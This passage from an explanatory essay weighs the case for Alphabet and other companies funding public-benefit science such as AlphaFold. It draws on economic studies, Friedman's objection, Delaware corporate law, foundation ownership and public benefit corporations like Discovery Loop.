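Quartz doubts that investors would fund such open-ended research without their current optimism about AI. Rogers (2026), in *Bell Labs 2.0?*, an article in *Science*, calls Episteme's aim of freeing research from bureaucracy a "tall task" in the light of history. The new laboratories are also small by comparison. At Bell Labs' rate of spending in the early 1980s, $300 million would last

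$300 million ÷ $7,000 million a year × 365 = 16 days

A small laboratory can still make an important discovery, since only a few people worked on the first transistor. But Bell Labs received new money whenever Americans paid their telephone bills. A laboratory without a profitable parent has to persuade investors or donors to keep funding it.

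## Arguments for and against companies paying for public-benefit science

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs because few could use another telephone company. Alphabet funds science from profits that it could instead give to shareholders or spend on commercial projects. Whether it should do so depends on what a company can do for science that other funders can't, and on whose money it is spending.

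### Computing power, data and engineers

Companies have far more computing power than universities. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 large AI computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, and the leading public ones 1.9 times. The gap therefore grows by a factor of

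2.7 ÷ 1.9 = 1.4 a year

and doubles about every two years. In early 2025 the American government's El Capitan had about 22% of the performance of the largest company system. On those trends, the figure would have been about 15% a year later. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 credits companies with more than 90% of the previous year's notable AI models. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 20 times the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities.

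But DeepMind's best-known science didn't need that much computing. Many universities could have afforded to train AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast. The gap in computing between companies and universities matters more for systems built on Gemini, such as Co-Scientist. A company could also narrow it by giving universities time on its computers.

The argument that companies have the necessary data is even weaker, because the protein and weather models were trained on public archives and the patient records came from public hospitals. Google's own data were essential mainly to the work on cooling its data centres.

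A better reason for companies to pay for this science is that they can maintain engineering teams. Much university research depends on doctoral students and junior scientists on short contracts, who need first-author papers. Few of them can spend years as one of 34 authors, improving one part of a shared program. DeepMind could pay experienced engineers to do that work and keep the team together after a design failed.

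### Long projects without grant applications

University scientists also spend a lot of time asking for money and accounting for it. In a 2018 survey, American researchers estimated that 44% of their time on federally funded projects went on paperwork and other requirements. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health lasts at most five years, and a scientist who has little to show by then may not get another. Alphabet can fund research for ten years without requiring scientists to apply for grants.

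There is good evidence that patient funding helps research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists on ordinary federal grants with equally accomplished ones supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people instead of projects, gives them more time and tolerates early failure. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also produced more papers that hardly anyone cited, which suggests that they took more risks.

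The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a charity, so the study is evidence for patient funding in general, not for company funding in particular. Companies can be less patient than grant agencies. A federal grant usually runs to the end of its term, while Google could move Jumper to a coding team at any time.

### What the company gets back

A company may recover part of the cost through its reputation, recruitment or later products. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, distinguished three reasons why companies give money away:

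- Giving is profitable in the long run, even if a manager worried about the next quarter would refuse.
- Investors, customers or employees want to do some good, and the company does it on their behalf.
- Managers or directors want to support causes they care about, and they use the company's money.

Google's weather research fits the long-run profit motive because the forecasts improve Search and Maps. Scientists who accept lower pay in return for permission to publish are giving through their employer. Hassabis's decision to release AlphaFold despite friction inside Google may have been partly his own philanthropy as a manager, although it also helped Google's reputation.

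These returns can be substantial. In the earlier example, a company spends $100 million on a research programme and recovers $22 million, losing $78 million. If the programme's openness lets the company hire 500 researchers for $40,000 a year less than they would otherwise demand, it saves $20 million in one year, or about a quarter of the loss.

Relying on such returns limits what a company will give. A company that gives only for long-run profit will stop when it no longer expects a profit, and will restrict a result once it becomes valuable enough to sell. Such a company needs no moral argument for giving. It is harder to say whether managers should go further and give up profit they don't expect to recover.

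### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that companies should not pay for public causes. An executive works for the shareholders, he wrote, and they usually want as much profit as law and ethical custom allow. If the executive gives some of it to a public cause, he is "spending someone else's money for a general social interest". He is in effect taxing shareholders and choosing how to spend the revenue, although nobody elected him to do either. He may also be good at running a business without knowing which causes deserve the money. Friedman thought that people who consider a cause urgent should persuade voters to pay for it, or pay for it themselves.

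Friedman did not object to owners giving up their own profits. Page and Brin control Alphabet, but their high-vote shares are only about 6% of the company. Even if they also hold an equal number of ordinary shares, other shareholders bear more than 85% of the cost of anything Alphabet gives away.

One reply is that Alphabet's shareholders agreed to this. Before Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, Page and Brin wrote in a letter to buyers that it was not a conventional company and would pursue projects that might not pay off soon. Investors who expected the company to give money away could offer less for the shares, and a buyer who paid the lower price loses nothing when the company does as it said. But Page and Brin didn't mention protein structures in the letter or say how much they would spend on such projects. Many people now own Alphabet through pension funds that buy shares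 in every large company, so their ownership is weak evidence that they agreed.

Friedman's doubts about expertise apply to some projects more than others. DeepMind's managers knew a great deal about neural networks, and the CASP contest gave them an outside test of whether they had chosen well. They knew less about which crystals chemists would find useful.

Friedman also accepted that a company may spend money on its local community to attract better employees, for example, which he regarded as ordinary self-interest. He objected to calling it social responsibility. His argument therefore doesn't count against most of Google's weather research. It applies to any part of the science budget that neither Google nor its staff would pay for out of self-interest.

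### What directors may legally do

Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's courts decide what its directors owe shareholders. Directors may consider other people's interests if doing so is "rationally related" to long-term profit, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024). They can't openly put those interests first. In a 2010 case, the directors of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court ruled that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders.

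Courts have long been generous about what counts as a benefit to the company. In 1951 A.P. Smith, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants with about 300 employees, gave Princeton University $1,500, and some shareholders objected. The company's president called the gift a sound investment that would bring goodwill and a supply of trained staff. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the gift. Jacobs (1953), the judge who wrote the opinion in *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow*, noted that the gift was modest and that Princeton was not a "pet charity" of the directors. He also cited a 1921 English case in which a chemical company gave £100,000 for scientific education and research. The English court accepted that the company needed a supply of scientists, even though they might work for someone else.

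In Delaware a statute settles whether companies may make such gifts at all. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets every corporation make donations for "charitable, scientific or educational purposes". The amount still has to be reasonable. Lexplug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson* describes a company with an income of over $19 million that gave $528,000, or about 2.8%, to a foundation controlled by its majority shareholder. The court approved, using as a guide the tax rules of the time, which allowed deductions for gifts of up to 5% of income. One Delaware judge, Travis Laster, would give directors even more freedom and ask only whether a gift was rational, according to a lawyer's blog post, *May A Board Give All The Corporate Assets To Charity?*

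DeepMind's research is also much easier to defend legally than a gift, because Alphabet owns the results and can use them. Even if a court treated all of DeepMind's 2024 turnover as a donation, it would equal only 1.5% of Alphabet's operating profit that year. Alphabet's directors therefore have wide legal discretion to fund public-benefit science, but they aren't obliged to.

A shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that directors have a wider duty to do what is best for the whole economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the same judge dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to people as investors in that one company (Laster, 2024). The case was about the harm Meta allegedly causes, but the opinion also mentions research as an activity that benefits outsiders.

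The losing argument makes some economic sense when applied to research. Suppose other listed companies keep $80 million of the value of the $100 million programme above. An investor who owns the same small fraction of every company shares in

$22 million + $80 million = $102 million

and doesn't lose from the research, although someone who owns only Alphabet does. The $80 million is invented, and if customers receive nearly all the benefit, as Nordhaus estimated, the true figure could be far lower. But an index fund with shares in Alphabet and in the drug companies that use AlphaFold has less reason to object than Friedman assumed.

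### What shareholders can't do for themselves

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers should serve the shareholders, but not that shareholders want only money. They ask why someone who would spend $100 of their own to prevent $120 of pollution would not want a company they own to do the same.

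Their answer depends on whether the good deed can be separated from the business. A company that gives cash to charity does nothing its shareholders couldn't do with a larger dividend, so Friedman is right about such gifts. But if Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, shareholders who dislike mass shootings can't cheaply undo the harm by spending their dividends on gun control, so it may be better for Walmart not to sell them.

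Their model gives each shareholder a weight between 0 and 1 for how much a dollar of benefit to other people counts against a dollar of profit. They wrote it for pollution, but it works for research too. A shareholder should vote for a project if

profit given up < weight × benefit to outsiders

A $100 million cash grant costs shareholders $100 million and gives the university the same amount, so no shareholder with a weight below 1 votes for it. The university may use the money to produce something worth much more, but it would do the same with money shareholders gave it directly.

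A protein model could be different. Suppose the $100 million programme above, which is worth $1 billion to society, produces one. The company gives up $78 million and outsiders gain $978 million. A shareholder votes for it with any weight above

78 ÷ 978 = 8%

This holds only if the shareholders couldn't have bought the same research elsewhere, and in 2018 it was at least doubtful that they could. They could have given their dividends to university groups, but none of the rival teams came close to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. DeepMind already had a team, which used skills from the company's other AI research.

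The case for releasing a finished model is much stronger than the case for funding its development, because only the owner can publish the weights and shareholders couldn't do it themselves with money from dividends. On Hart and Zingales's test, Alphabet therefore had a better reason to give AlphaFold 2 away than to start the project. DeepMind's gifts to universities fail the test unless they bring in recruits or useful research. Calico is harder to judge. It hopes to profit from its drugs, but its biological research doesn't depend on anything Google already does, and shareholders who care about ageing could fund another laboratory.

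Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on such policies. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out that a vote would also ease Friedman's worry about managers who pursue their own causes, because managers would no longer decide alone. Such votes are more realistic now than they were in 1970. Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) describes shareholders who press companies to act on social issues even when doing so lowers their market value somewhat. At Alphabet, though, an ordinary vote would reveal only what Page and Brin want, so the company would have to count the other shareholders' votes separately to learn their views.

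### Who chooses the topics, and for how long

Even if shareholders approve of this spending, the public might have reason to worry, because a company chooses problems that suit its methods and its image. Protein structure and weather had large public archives and clear ways to score predictions, which made them attractive to an AI laboratory. Diseases with few patient records and questions that need years of fieldwork lack both, so they may get less attention if companies pay for more of science.

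Every funder neglects some research, however. Grant committees tend to avoid risky proposals, and charities follow their donors' interests. A country with several kinds of funder is more likely to support work that one of them neglects, so the objection is serious only if companies displace the others.

Companies can also stop supporting a project whenever they like. Google withdrew Streams, and AbbVie left Calico. Governments sometimes break their commitments too. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of research grants and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut after a public argument and a recorded vote, whereas nobody outside Alphabet had a say when it broke up the AlphaFold team.

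Another concern is that companies may fund science to win goodwill, particularly a company that a court has found to be an illegal monopolist. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that the charitable foundations of large American companies gave more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that about 6% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times as large as the companies' open political donations.

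A biologist can use the AlphaFold database whatever Google's motives were. The harm would come if the database led politicians or scientists to treat Google more leniently, which is difficult to detect. One safeguard is to let outsiders measure the benefits. DeepMind paid for an independent study of AlphaFold 2 but publicised mainly the flattering results.

### Scientists who leave universities

Companies hire many of their scientists from universities, so part of the research they add would otherwise have been done elsewhere. In 2011, about 41% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry and about 42% into universities, according to Stanford's AI Index. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%.

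Losing professors may matter more than losing graduates, because professors train the next generation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin (2024) examined AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was strongest when the departing professors held permanent posts or worked on deep learning, the technique behind most of DeepMind's systems.

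The loss to science is smaller if the scientists keep publishing, and a company may let them do work that they couldn't have done at a university. Suppose a researcher would produce work worth 10 units to the public at a university and 15 at a company. If the company releases everything, the public gains 5 units from the move. If it releases half, the public loses 2.5, even before counting the students the researcher would have taught. An open corporate laboratory can therefore be good for science even when it recruits heavily, but each new restriction on publishing weakens the case for it.

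### Governments, foundations and nonprofit institutes

Friedman preferred to leave taxing and spending to elected governments. An extra 1% tax on Alphabet's 2025 operating profit would raise $1.29 billion, not far below DeepMind's total turnover in 2024. Voters could decide how to use the money, and every profitable company could pay, not only those with generous founders. Governments also built the archives that the protein and weather models depend on. But a government laboratory would also need a team of engineers, and it would have to compete for them on public-sector pay.

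Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, thinks governments needn't pay for science at all. He points out that Britain industrialised with little state funding for research, while France funded science and fell behind. America, too, became rich before its federal government spent much on research. He also argues that copying is costly, relying on a 1981 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, which found that imitating a new product cost about 65% as much as developing it. Companies that want to understand others' work must employ scientists of their own, and those scientists make discoveries too.

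Mansfield found that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as developing it, so using existing knowledge is not always free. But he studied products, and a biologist who looks up a structure in the AlphaFold database pays far less than 65% of what it cost to produce. Drug companies have solved many protein structures that they have never published, so private funding alone seems unlikely to have produced anything like the Protein Data Bank.

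A charity can also own a company and spend its profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, and owns about 28% of its shares. In 2024 the foundation awarded about $1.5 billion in grants, and it paid for most of Gefion, an AI supercomputer that Danish researchers can use. This arrangement largely meets Friedman's objection, because the foundation gives away its own income and the company's managers can concentrate on selling medicines. The foundation can also choose research independently of the company's products.

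Foundation ownership doesn't remove commercial pressure, though, because a foundation that depends on one company has to care how well that company competes. Novo Nordisk lost more than half its market value between mid-2024 and late 2025. In October 2025 its chair and six other directors said they would step down after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation over how quickly to change the board.

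Nonprofit institutes can do public-benefit science without a parent company. The Arc Institute in California, which opened in 2021 with $650 million from donors, released a DNA model called Evo 2 in 2025. Anyone, including companies, may use its code, weights and training data, while Google's terms for AlphaGenome's weights are more restrictive. But the institute trained Evo 2 in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, using more than 2,000 NVIDIA chips. FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind the research assistant Robin, set up a company in 2025 to sell its tools. Donors can pay for a good laboratory, but one that builds large AI systems still tends to partner with a company or start one.

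### Public benefit corporations and Discovery Loop

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose, the interests of people the company affects, and shareholders' returns, so they don't have to justify every decision by its effect on profit. An ordinary Delaware company can probably write similar duties into its charter, though the court's remarks on this aren't binding, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

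Jeff Dean chose this form for Discovery Loop, the company he left Google to start in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Axios reported that Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop announced on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion. The venture-capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet took part, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026).

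Discovery Loop wants AI agents to propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, with thousands of these loops running at once. It has started with its own machine-learning research and hopes to move on to better medicines and cheaper solar energy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. By December it had 43 staff, had run more than 5,000 loops to improve its own models and infrastructure, and had shown early results to a small group of companies. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether the method will work in medicine or energy, where experiments are slower and cost more than running a program.

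Discovery Loop gives Alphabet another way to support research, as an investor instead of a parent. Alphabet shares in any profit but doesn't decide who works on what, so it can't move Dean's team to Gemini. It still has some influence because Google will supply Discovery Loop's computing for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. The company's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2026), describe a long-term partnership, and Pichai told staff that the two companies would work together on software for machine-learning systems. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last about 15 months at DeepMind's 2019 rate of spending. A company of 43 people can make the money last longer, but computing on the scale Dean describes is expensive, and the company will probably need more investors or paying customers.

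Its legal form offers the public little protection if those investors want secrecy. Delaware doesn't require a public benefit corporation to publish research. Such a company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the purpose, and a majority can vote to abandon it. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations too, and both compete with Google for customers and researchers.

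### Commitments a company can't take back

A company of any legal form can make its support for science more dependable by giving someone else the power to hold it to a promise. Announcing a budget gives no one that power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team. In their 2004 letter, Page and Brin said they intended to give about 1% of Google's equity and profits to a foundation "in some form", which left outsiders with nothing to enforce.

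An endowment is safer, because the money leaves the company. The amount needed is

endowment = yearly budget ÷ share spent each year

A fund that spends 4% a year would need $2.5 billion to provide $100 million annually. That is about 2% of Alphabet's operating profit for 2025. Independent trustees could then keep paying for the research after a change of chief executive or a bad year for advertising. But Google's engineers are the best reason for involving a company, and a separate fund could contract for their time only if Google agreed.

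Licences can protect results that already exist. The AlphaFold database carries a Creative Commons licence that DeepMind can't revoke for anyone who follows its terms. The Apache licence on AlphaFold 2's code is similarly irrevocable. Google's terms for AlphaGenome, by contrast, let the company change the conditions or withdraw the model. An irrevocable licence covers only what the company has released, so it couldn't stop DeepMind from restricting AlphaFold 3's weights.

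Independent hosting can keep scientific data available after a company loses interest. EMBL-EBI runs the AlphaFold database, and anyone can download a copy, so the predictions would remain available if Google left the partnership. Software that needs regular maintenance requires more than hosting. The Royal Free could have asked DeepMind to deposit the code for Streams with a third party, which would release it to the hospital if DeepMind stopped supporting the app. Businesses often make such escrow agreements with their suppliers. The hospital would still have needed engineers to run the app.

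The best time to ask a company to commit to releasing its research is before anyone knows what the research is worth. In 2018, when DeepMind had no drug-design company to protect, it could have promised to release every later version of AlphaFold. By 2024, the same promise would have taken away the head start of Isomorphic, the drug-design company. Public archives could attach conditions to their data, such as requiring companies to wait no longer than a fixed period before releasing any model trained on it. The Protein Data Bank currently imposes no such condition. Adding one would make companies share more, but it would also complicate access for everyone else, and some companies might decide not to start the research.
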